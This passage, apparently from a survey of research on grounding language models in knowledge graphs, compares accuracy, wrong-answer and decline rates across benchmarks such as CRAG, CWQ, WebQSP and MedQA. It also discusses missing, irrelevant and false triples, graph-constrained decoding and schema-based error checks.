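The prompts probably differed too. The models' scores without the graph match the average from a prompt that allowed them to use memory, while in most of the tests with triples, the prompt told them to use only the supplied facts. Canedo retracted an earlier finding that graph facts hurt performance on multi-hop questions, because the prompts in that comparison differed in the same way.

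### Where retrieval made models give more wrong answers

None of these figures separate wrong answers from declined ones, but Yang and colleagues did so when they tested models on 1,335 CRAG questions. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when unsure and graded the responses automatically. The systems also had to identify the entities in each question themselves.

The table shows the results in percent for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024.

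| Source of facts | GPT-4 Turbo: correct | Declined | Wrong | Llama 3 70B: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 33.5 | 53.0 | 13.5 | 32.3 | 38.8 | 28.9 |
| Up to 5 web pages | 35.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| Up to 5 web pages and graph data | 41.3 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 29.2 |
| Up to 50 web pages and graph data | 43.6 | 26.3 | 30.1 | 40.6 | 27.8 | 31.6 |

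When GPT-4 Turbo was given web pages, its wrong answers rose from 13.5% to 28.2%, while its correct answers rose by only 2.4 points. It declined to answer far fewer questions, but most of its additional answers were wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase in errors to irrelevant material in the search results.

Adding graph data to the five web pages raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers by 5.4 percentage points and reduced its wrong answers by 3.1. But it still gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as it did from memory. On CRAG's truthfulness score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, it scored highest without retrieval (20.0, compared with 16.2 with the five pages and graph data).

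Without retrieval, Llama 3 declined to answer less often than GPT-4 Turbo, so retrieval did less harm. Its truthfulness score rose from 3.4 to 8.3 with five web pages and graph data. The share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 47% without retrieval to 44% with both sources, while GPT-4 Turbo's share rose from 29% to 38%.

Yang and colleagues didn't test graph data without web pages, so these results can't show whether the graph alone would have caused as many errors. The graph also had an advantage, because about 45% of CRAG's questions came from graph data.

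### Does the graph add knowledge or caution?

Li and colleagues tested graph facts without web pages. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's Hit and its score under their version of CRAG's rule, rescaled to 0–100. The table covers only questions whose answers are in the graph data.

| Triples in the prompt | CWQ: Hit | CWQ: score | WebQSP: Hit | WebQSP: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 44.2 | 70.9 | 60.2 |
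| 100 random, answers removed | 31.6 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 57.1 |
| 100 random | 42.9 | 54.8 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| 100 most similar to the question | 53.8 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 73.0 |
| 100 from SubgraphRAG | 70.0 | 64.2 | 91.3 | 82.2 |
| 500 from SubgraphRAG | 72.8 | 62.8 | 92.4 | 82.0 |

SubgraphRAG improved both measures by a wide margin, so good retrieval did make the answers more truthful. But part of the improvement did not come from finding the right facts. On CWQ, random triples lowered Hit slightly but raised the score by 10.6 points, about half of SubgraphRAG's gain.

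Even triples that couldn't contain the answer improved the CWQ score, although they made the model much less likely to answer correctly. The model must have declined more questions or listed fewer wrong answers, perhaps because the prompt told it to base its answers on the triples. On WebQSP, where the model knew more of the answers, these triples lowered both the score and the chance of a correct answer.

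Selecting more triples produced more correct answers but also more errors. With 500 triples instead of 100, Hit on CWQ rose by 2.8 points while the score fell by 1.4. A developer who looked only at Hit would choose 500 triples, which is the worse choice if wrong answers do more harm than missing ones.

Grounding also changed where the errors came from. On CWQ, 42% of the individual answers that GPT-4o-mini gave with SubgraphRAG were wrong, and 93% of these wrong answers appeared in the retrieved triples. The model rarely invented a name, but it often chose the wrong name from a list of real facts. With Reasoning on Graphs, 52% to 54% of the answers were wrong, and more than a third of those wrong answers didn't appear in the retrieved triples.

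An answer that appears in the triples can seem better supported than it is, because the triple may be true but irrelevant to the question.

GPT-4o-mini usually answered even when it lacked the necessary facts. On CWQ, it declined to answer only 20% of the questions whose answers were missing from the graph data, compared with 7% of the questions that the data could answer.

### Think-on-Graph's 50% reduction

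Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Think-on-Graph and of the same model without a graph into hallucinations, refusals to answer and answers in the wrong format. On GrailQA, using the graph reduced hallucinations by about 50% and refusals by about 60%. Format errors rose slightly, partly because longer prompts and responses sometimes exceeded the length limit, but they made up less than 3%.

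However, Sun and colleagues counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so the 50% figure mostly restates the improvement in accuracy. With ChatGPT, accuracy on GrailQA rose from 29.4% to 68.7%, so failures of all kinds fell by 56%.

The breakdown shows that wrong and declined answers both fell. On CRAG, by contrast, retrieval turned many of GPT-4 Turbo's declined answers into wrong ones. Reducing both is easier on GrailQA, because its graph contains an answer to every question.

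The graph doesn't account for every correct answer. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of the correct answers relied entirely on the model's memory, and another 7% combined memory with facts from the graph.

### Graph facts or text?

In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, three clinicians rated answers to 250 questions about recovery after surgery without knowing which system had produced them. All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and drew on the same source material. Accuracy was 94.8% with text retrieval and 56.0% with graph retrieval.

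A third system combined text and the graph and reached 96.8%. It beat text alone by five questions out of 250, which could be chance. It also had other advantages, such as a second retrieval stage, so even a real improvement might not come from the graph.

The best evidence for graphs is that they can supply facts a web search misses. Yang and colleagues estimate that 50 web pages for each question contained the answer to 93% of the CRAG questions that people wrote from web content, but only 74% of those based on graph data. Facts about less popular entities were harder to find on the web. A graph can also return one specific value, such as a company's share price on a certain date, without pages of surrounding text. This fits the finding that graph data improved GPT-4 Turbo's answers even when the model already had web pages.

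A well-built search product can do much better than these simple systems. Yang and colleagues also tested five commercial assistants that search the web, including ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Copilot Pro. People judged 74% of Copilot Pro's responses perfect or acceptable and 18% wrong. The other four answered 16% to 25% of the questions incorrectly. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the simple systems, because people did the grading and the products had access to other sources, possibly including graphs.

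When a system already has the right passage, converting it to triples may not improve the answer. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested this with 80 questions about 40 invented medical facts. Accuracy was 20% without a source and 100% with either the passage or a graph.

The graph did reduce the number of model calls. A language model extracted each fact once, in 40 calls, and an ordinary program answered the other 40 questions from the graph. With text, the model had to read a passage for each of the 80 questions. The reduction grows if people ask about the same facts often, but extraction can introduce mistakes that a system working from the original text would avoid.

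### Medical questions

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested whether a graph helps when a model has probably learned the facts in training. They used MedQA's multiple-choice exam questions and PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes.

One method retrieved the triples around the entities most similar to the question. The other had GPT-4.1 write database queries, which it could revise twice if they failed or returned nothing. Four OpenAI models of different strengths received the same retrieved facts.

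For comparison, the researchers created a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, which no model could have learned about. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, similar triples | MedQA, queries | Fictional facts, no graph | Fictional facts, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100.0 |
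| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 |

On MedQA, the graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction, which is within the margin of error. On the fictional facts, every model without the graph did about as well as random guessing among four options, and every model with it answered almost perfectly.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the graph was redundant on MedQA because the models already knew its facts. This is plausible, but poor retrieval could explain part of the result. The queries returned something for 82% of the questions, but not necessarily the fact needed to answer them.

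GPT-4o-mini scored 82.7% on MedQA here without a graph, slightly more than the 80.2% it scored with KGFR in Cui and colleagues' test, though the two tests used different selections of questions.

Small tests can give misleading results. In a pilot with eight questions, the graph seemed to raise the weakest model's score by 25 points and lower the strongest model's by 12.5. The pattern disappeared in a test with 200 questions.

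Both researchers work at Samyama, which develops the graph database they used. The finding of no improvement on MedQA is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. A short program without a language model also answered the questions about fictional facts perfectly, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Finding facts in a hospital's real records would be much harder.

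*A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* measures unsupported claims rather than exam scores. The researchers gave 80 questions to a language model with and without a graph, and could compare the answers to 78 of them. They found at least one unsupported factual statement in 11 of the answers given without the graph and in none of those given with it. If the graph made no difference, the chance of all 11 differences favouring it would be about 1 in 2,000.

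But with only 78 answers, the true rate with the graph could still be nearly 4%. The system could also reply that it had too little evidence, which may have prevented some unsupported statements. The researchers caution that their results don't show that graphs eliminate hallucinations.

### Statistics

Grounding suits statistical questions because many figures change every year and a wrong number can look as plausible as the right one. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected language models to Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics from organisations such as the United Nations and national census bureaus.

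Researchers tried two methods. In the first, they trained a model to write plain-language queries for statistics as it composed its answer. For instance, a model writing about a country's unemployment could insert a query for the official rate where the number belongs. In the second, a program fetched relevant tables and put them in the prompt before the model answered.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that these methods improved factual accuracy, but describe the work as an early step. Checking a number against an official source can catch a wrong figure, but the model can still draw a false conclusion from a correct one.

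Models can make more mistakes about time and relationships than about numbers. *FactNet* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o answered English questions about facts from a graph without access to it. The model got 16.5% of quantities wrong, compared with 34.2% of facts involving time and 31.7% of relationships between entities. The quantity questions may have asked for more stable figures than those in Data Commons.

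### Few tests use current models

Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. A newer comparison, *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same 100 medical questions with and without a biomedical graph. The models could search patient records with or without the graph, so the test measures what a graph adds to a system that already has other data. The scores combine correctness with ease of interpretation, so they don't give an error rate.

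Chenene and colleagues used a still newer model, gpt-6-luna, in *Wikidata Search Traces*, but they compared two ways of searching a graph and didn't test the model without one. Newer models probably know more of the facts in public graphs, which would reduce the benefit of grounding, but they may also be better at finding the right facts and rejecting irrelevant ones, which would increase it. Repeating CRAG's comparison with a current model, and counting wrong and declined answers separately, would help show which effect is stronger.

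### When is the gain large?

Small models usually gain more than large ones when another program selects the facts for them. In Li and colleagues' tests, SubgraphRAG's triples raised Hit on CWQ by 31.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 25.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, again counting only questions with answers in the graph data. Smaller models also gained the most from KAPING. But a stronger model can gain more when it has to explore the graph itself, as GPT-4 did with Think-on-Graph. Size makes little difference when no model could have learned the facts in training, as with the fictional drugs.

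Answers about obscure entities also have more room for improvement. Yang and colleagues divided CRAG's graph-based questions into three groups by entity popularity. With 50 web pages and graph data, GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness score rose by 7 points for the middle group and 6 points for the least popular one, but fell by 4 points for the most popular. The model had already learned more about popular entities, so retrieval had less to add and could still introduce errors.

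The language of the question may matter for a similar reason. In the *FactNet* test, GPT-4o's error rate without a graph was 22.4% in English and 44.1% in the lowest of three language tiers. It declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions, so most of its failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. A graph could help because it can store a fact once and attach names in many languages, although the test didn't measure how much it would help.

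The evidence is mixed on whether grounding helps more with multi-hop questions. Think-on-Graph improved GPT-4's accuracy more on CWQ than on WebQSP, whose questions usually need fewer hops. But with ChatGPT, Sun and colleagues measured a gain of 33 points on SimpleQuestions, where every answer is one hop away, and only 7 points on QALD-10, which has many multi-hop questions. ChatGPT answered only 20% of SimpleQuestions correctly without the graph, which left more room for improvement.

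Canedo also found a larger benefit for one-hop questions, even though a program had selected the triples using the correct queries. Models often struggle to answer multi-hop questions from memory, so the potential gain is large, but a retriever also has more chances to miss a necessary fact. On KGQAGen-10k, where the questions are meant to need at least two hops, GPT-4o achieved only a fifth of the potential gain.

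The benefit of grounding is clearest for recent and private facts, provided the graph contains them. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't answer any of the questions about Northwind's company records without the database.

However, models can sometimes answer questions about recent facts without a graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models which of several new drugs treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026. Without a graph, the models chose correctly about 84% of the time, although most of the models predated the approvals. Drug names often contain a clue, such as the ending "-penem" for a type of antibiotic.

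The exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name doesn't reveal its use. The models identified it in only one of 12 attempts, while the system with the graph answered correctly.

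## What happens when the graph is wrong or the model ignores it?

Grounding can fail because the graph lacks the fact a question needs, or contains one that is false or out of date. It can also fail because the retriever returns triples irrelevant to the answer, or because the model ignores the triples and answers from memory.

### Missing facts

The usual test questions don't show what happens when facts are missing, because Freebase has an answer to every one. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed triples from the graph. In one test, they deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of all triples at random. In the other, they found the shortest paths between each question's topic entity and its answer, picked one path at random and deleted one of its triples.

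They tested Reasoning on Graphs, Think-on-Graph with Llama 2 70B, and G-Retriever, which selects a small connected subgraph and encodes it for the model. The table shows accuracy, measured as the average percentage of a question's correct answers that appeared in the response.

| System | Questions | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted | One path cut | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | WebQSP | 76.75 | 72.15 | 65.43 | 50.46 |
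| Reasoning on Graphs | CWQ | 57.49 | 53.23 | 52.95 | 35.40 |
| Think-on-Graph | WebQSP | 44.19 | 41.61 | 38.25 | 34.63 |
| Think-on-Graph | CWQ | 48.94 | 46.14 | 44.56 | 34.39 |
| G-Retriever | WebQSP | 53.43 | 50.88 | 49.36 | 29.72 |
| G-Retriever | CWQ | 35.39 | 33.78 | 33.56 | 14.86 |

All three systems did better with a damaged graph than with none. Deleting 20% of the triples reduced their gains from the graph by between 8% and 27%. This is a fairly small loss, since a two-hop path has only a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving such a deletion. Freebase often stores a fact twice or has several paths to an answer, which probably helped.

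Cutting a single path did more damage. On WebQSP, Reasoning on Graphs lost 43% of its gain and Think-on-Graph lost 62%, although other paths to the answer often remained. For example, one question was which country Justin Bieber was born in. After the researchers deleted (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada), the graph still contained his birthplace, London, and the fact that this London is in Canada. None of the three systems found the answer. Reasoning on Graphs answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario".

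Zhou and colleagues suggest that trained systems such as Reasoning on Graphs rely on a small set of learned search patterns. They acknowledge that some of the deleted facts were impossible to infer from the rest of the graph, so part of the loss was unavoidable.

The effect of missing triples also depends on where they are in the graph. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, removed up to 30% of the triples from the small subgraphs that come with KGQAGen-10k questions. Removing triples next to the answer did the most damage. Removing triples around the question's entity that didn't touch the answer often made no difference and sometimes helped.

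One remedy for an incomplete graph is to propose the missing triples. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) works out which relations an entity of a given type usually has, then uses embeddings of the graph to suggest plausible entities for the missing triples. The language model chooses among the suggestions. With incomplete graphs, this worked better than comparable methods that had no training on the questions. The advantage held for several language models, which suggests that a stronger model alone doesn't make up for missing evidence. But the proposed triples are guesses, and a wrong one can look just like a recorded fact.

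Text can also supply the missing triples. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes experiments that use Wikipedia articles to fill in deleted triples. They measure how many of the new triples match the deleted ones and, separately, how many have a passage that supports them. Only the second check is possible in real use, because nobody knows what the missing triple should be.

### Irrelevant facts

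KAPING always gives the model the ten triples most similar to the question, even if none of them is useful. Baek and colleagues found that the triples greatly improved the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 when they contained the answer, but when they didn't, the model did worse than it did without any triples. The triples lacked the answer for three quarters of the Mintaka questions.

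Random triples can do more harm to a strong model. Adding ten of them raised the eleven models' average accuracy but made the largest GPT-3 model less accurate on two of the three tests. Its accuracy fell from 67.60% to 60.64% on WebQSP with Wikidata, and from 56.33% to 51.56% on Mintaka.

Newer models may be less affected by irrelevant documents. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini five documents per question, some of them irrelevant. As the share of irrelevant documents rose, GPT-3.5 became less accurate, while GPT-4o-mini did not.

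The researchers also built a small graph from the five documents and gave the model that instead. On questions that require facts from several documents, with 40% irrelevant material, GPT-3.5 scored 34% with the plain documents and between 71% and 78% with the graph, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, gained very little from the graph, scoring 80% with the documents and between 73% and 83% with the graph. Because the graph came from the documents, the test is only indirect evidence about graphs such as Wikidata.

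### False and outdated facts

Baek and colleagues asked GPT-3 where the singer Alex Chilton died. Without triples, it answered that he had died in a car accident in 1979. With triples from Wikidata, it correctly answered that he had died of a heart attack in New Orleans on 17 March 2010. When the researchers changed the triples to Los Angeles, 1 September 2000 and pancreatic cancer, GPT-3 repeated all three false facts.

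They present this as an advantage because it suggests that a model can adapt to new facts without retraining. Grounding depends on this behaviour, since the graph can't correct a model that always answers from memory when the two disagree. But a model that follows the triples will also repeat their errors, and a triple alone doesn't show whether it is a correction or a mistake.

This is a single example, and GPT-3 had no correct memory to override. Amamou and colleagues gave models documents containing false answers to questions that the models could usually answer from memory. The last column in the table gives the range for four ways of building a graph from the same documents and prompting the model with it.

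| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with false documents | Correct with a graph of the false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 9% | 1–24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 0–35% |

GPT-4o-mini resisted the false documents fairly well but did much worse with the graphs. A document's text may contain clues that something is wrong, and a graph leaves most of them out. The 0% score came from a prompt that told the model to answer from the supplied information, a common instruction in grounded systems. The best result came from a prompt that also let the model use its own knowledge.

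With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini reportedly detected the errors every time and corrected 86% of them. These figures seem inconsistent with an accuracy of 35%, so the researchers probably counted the two results differently.

Facts in the prompt can also contradict each other. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, gave models short descriptions of families and asked how two people were related. When a description included one false relationship that conflicted with a true one, seven open models lost between 32% and 42% of their accuracy, and few of them mentioned the conflict. Models that reason before answering did report such conflicts, but they wrote about 250 to 720 tokens per question.

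A visible path can help a person find the error. Sun and colleagues asked Think-on-Graph for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. It answered "Bright House Field", and the path behind the answer had two triples:

- (Phillie Phanatic, team, Philadelphia Phillies)
- (Philadelphia Phillies, arena stadium, Bright House Field)

The first triple is correct, but the second uses an old name for the stadium, which had since been renamed Spectrum Field. A person who can see the path can correct that triple, and the correction then applies to every later question about the stadium.

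But someone first has to suspect that the answer is wrong and know the right one. The correction in the Think-on-Graph example was also out of date, because the stadium had been renamed BayCare Ballpark in 2021, two years before the paper appeared.

Jwa and colleagues tried to find false facts automatically. Their program looks for a second path between the two entities in a triple and checks whether it agrees with the triple. For instance, if one triple states that Ann is Mary's parent and others imply that they are sisters, at least one triple must be wrong. This worked well on contradictions the researchers had planted, most of which had a second path.

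Only 2.5% of facts linking two named entities had a second path in the short selections of triples that their system made for WebQSP and CWQ. When the researchers put a false fact into the graph before the selection, 43% of the affected WebQSP questions ended in an undetected wrong answer. The check did barely better than chance on naturally occurring errors, which language models identified by comparing facts with Wikidata.

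Short prompts partly explain why false triples go undetected. Keeping only the triples needed for the answer saves tokens and removes distractions, but it also removes most of the evidence that could expose a false triple. For WebQSP, 93% of SubgraphRAG's 100-triple selections included at least one fact with a second path, compared with 3% of the shorter selections.

### Correct answers from memory

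Think-on-Graph falls back on the language model's memory when its graph search fails, and about 20% of its correct answers came from memory alone. These answers count toward the whole system's accuracy, even though the graph contributed nothing to them.

A model can also write a path that looks like evidence but isn't in the graph. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to write a path and then an answer. When they asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, it wrote that he was born in Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer is right, but it contradicts the path that should support it.

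Among the questions the model answered correctly, only 62.4% of the paths on WebQSP and 48.1% on CWQ existed in the graph. The other correct answers must have come from memory or luck.

A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the graph. This matters most for facts that change, because a model that answers correctly from memory today will give the same answer after the graph is updated. A better test is to change the triples and see whether the answer changes. GPT-3's answer about Alex Chilton did, which is stronger evidence of grounding than its original correct answer.

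### Declining to answer

When a system lacks the necessary facts, its language model often answers instead of declining, as GPT-4o-mini usually did in Li and colleagues' tests of SubgraphRAG.

Jwa and colleagues had a program, instead of the model, decide whether to answer. For the questions about families, the program used rules such as "the father of one's sibling is one's own father" to check whether the answer followed from the facts in the prompt. If it didn't, the system declined. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy when the facts were complete and the rate at which it declined when a necessary fact was missing. The check raised this score by up to 31 points.

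However, on the questions with the clearest relationships, the three largest models already declined to answer on their own, and the check added at most two points. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the same rules had produced the answer key.

For questions about Freebase, which have no such rules, the program finds similar training questions and follows the chain of relations that most of them used. The researchers tried a strict version that uses no language model and answers only if the chain is clear and leads to exactly one entity. On questions set aside for this test, 90% of its WebQSP answers and 96% of its CWQ answers were right, but it answered only 18% of the WebQSP questions and 5% of the CWQ questions.

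Declining to answer also loses answers that the model would have got right from memory. This loss would have been small for the seven open models, which answered correctly from their own knowledge at most 4.7% of the time when the researchers removed a necessary fact from WebQSP prompts. These models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones probably remember more.

Think-on-Graph could lose up to a fifth of its correct answers if it declined to answer from memory. That may be worthwhile if many of its wrong answers also came from memory, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many did. Declining wouldn't prevent errors caused by false triples, because the model would appear to have all the facts it needs, so it wouldn't decline.

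### Restricting the output to real paths

Luo and colleagues developed Graph-Constrained Reasoning to prevent invented paths like the one to Tampa. Before the model starts writing, a program collects every path within two hops of the question's entities and converts the paths to tokens. It stores them in a trie, a tree in which paths that begin the same way share a branch.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program multiplies each probability by 1 if the token continues a stored path and by 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model has written "JaMarcus Russell → place of birth →". The only stored continuation is "Mobile", so the probability of "Tampa" becomes zero. The restriction ends with the path, and the model then writes an answer freely. The model produces ten paths with answers this way, and a second language model reads them all and gives the final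 answer.

With this restriction, every path behind a correct answer existed in the graph. Using GPT-4o-mini as the second model, the system reached a Hit of 92.2% on WebQSP and 75.8% on CWQ. The researchers call this "zero hallucination" reasoning, but they mean only that every path the system writes is in the graph. The system still gave no correct answer to about a quarter of the CWQ questions.

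A path that exists in the graph can still lead to a wrong answer. It may contain a false triple or be irrelevant to the question. If the necessary triple is missing, the model has to write some other path, even if it learned the right fact in training. Some CWQ questions need more than the two hops the program collects. Nothing restricts the second model, so it can misread or ignore the paths.

Even when a path exists in the graph and leads to the right answer, it may not prove that the answer is right. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system went from Ferguson to his son Thomas, then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, but the path shows only that they have a child together, and the same two relations could lead to a former partner.

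Finding relevant paths depended on training. Hit on WebQSP was only 28% when Llama 3.1 8B had the restriction but no training, and 93% after it was trained on the shortest paths between topic entities and answers. On CWQ, the restriction had almost no effect on Hit, and its main benefit is that a reader can look up every triple in the path.

### Checking answers against the schema

Many graphs have a schema, also called an ontology, which describes the kinds of entities in the graph and the relations they can have. A schema might state that only people have birth dates and that no city is a person. A program can check the query behind an answer against these rules, and if the query breaks one, the model has to try again.

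Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, illustrate what can happen with three questions about Dublin:

- **A caught error:** For "When was Dublin founded?", the model requests Dublin's birth date. The check flags the query because cities don't have birth dates.
- **A false alarm:** For "What is the population of Dublin?", the model correctly requests the population. The check flags the query because the schema doesn't list that relation, although the graph uses it.
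- **A missed error:** For "Who founded Dublin?", the model requests everyone born in Dublin. The query fits the schema, so the check passes it.

To find out how often each of these happens, researchers had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer questions about UniProt, a public graph of proteins. A program could check the queries behind 3,383 of the answers. Using the schema that UniProt's experts publish, it flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones.

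The schema's flags were right 1.6 percentage points more often than flags assigned at random to the same share of answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 points worse than random to 6.3 points better, so the check may have had no value.

The same check did much better on errors that the researchers had deliberately introduced into correct queries, catching 60% of them. Most of these altered queries returned nothing, so retrying after every empty result would have caught 79% of the errors with no false alarms. But that method caught only 2.5% of the errors the models made, because the models' wrong queries almost always returned something plausible.

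Two people examined a sample of the errors that no check had flagged. Most involved a wrong path through the graph or a wrong condition, such as searching too broad a group. As in the question about Dublin's founder, these queries use each relation properly but answer a different question from the one asked.

The reviewers attributed 17 of 32 sampled false alarms to terms missing from the schema and another 11 to the program treating information missing from the graph as a violation. The schema also contains errors. It requires decimal numbers for one relation, but all 139 of that relation's values in the graph are whole numbers.

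A schema derived automatically from the graph's data wrongly flagged fewer correct answers (3.5%), but it caught only 8.2% of wrong ones.

The false alarms did little direct harm. When the models retried after a flag from the published schema, they corrected 28% of the flagged wrong answers and made 1% of the flagged correct ones wrong. Each model's overall accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points, and a typical retry took about 66,000 tokens.

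When the model reviewed its own question, query and results, its error flags were right 15.8 points more often than random flags. But retries based on these reviews spoiled more answers than they fixed.

Schema checks may be more useful where models make more mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 96% of the generated UniProt questions correctly without a schema, which left few errors to catch. It was far less accurate on questions written by people, and on those the published schema's flags were better than random for UniProt but not for Rhea, a graph of chemical reactions.
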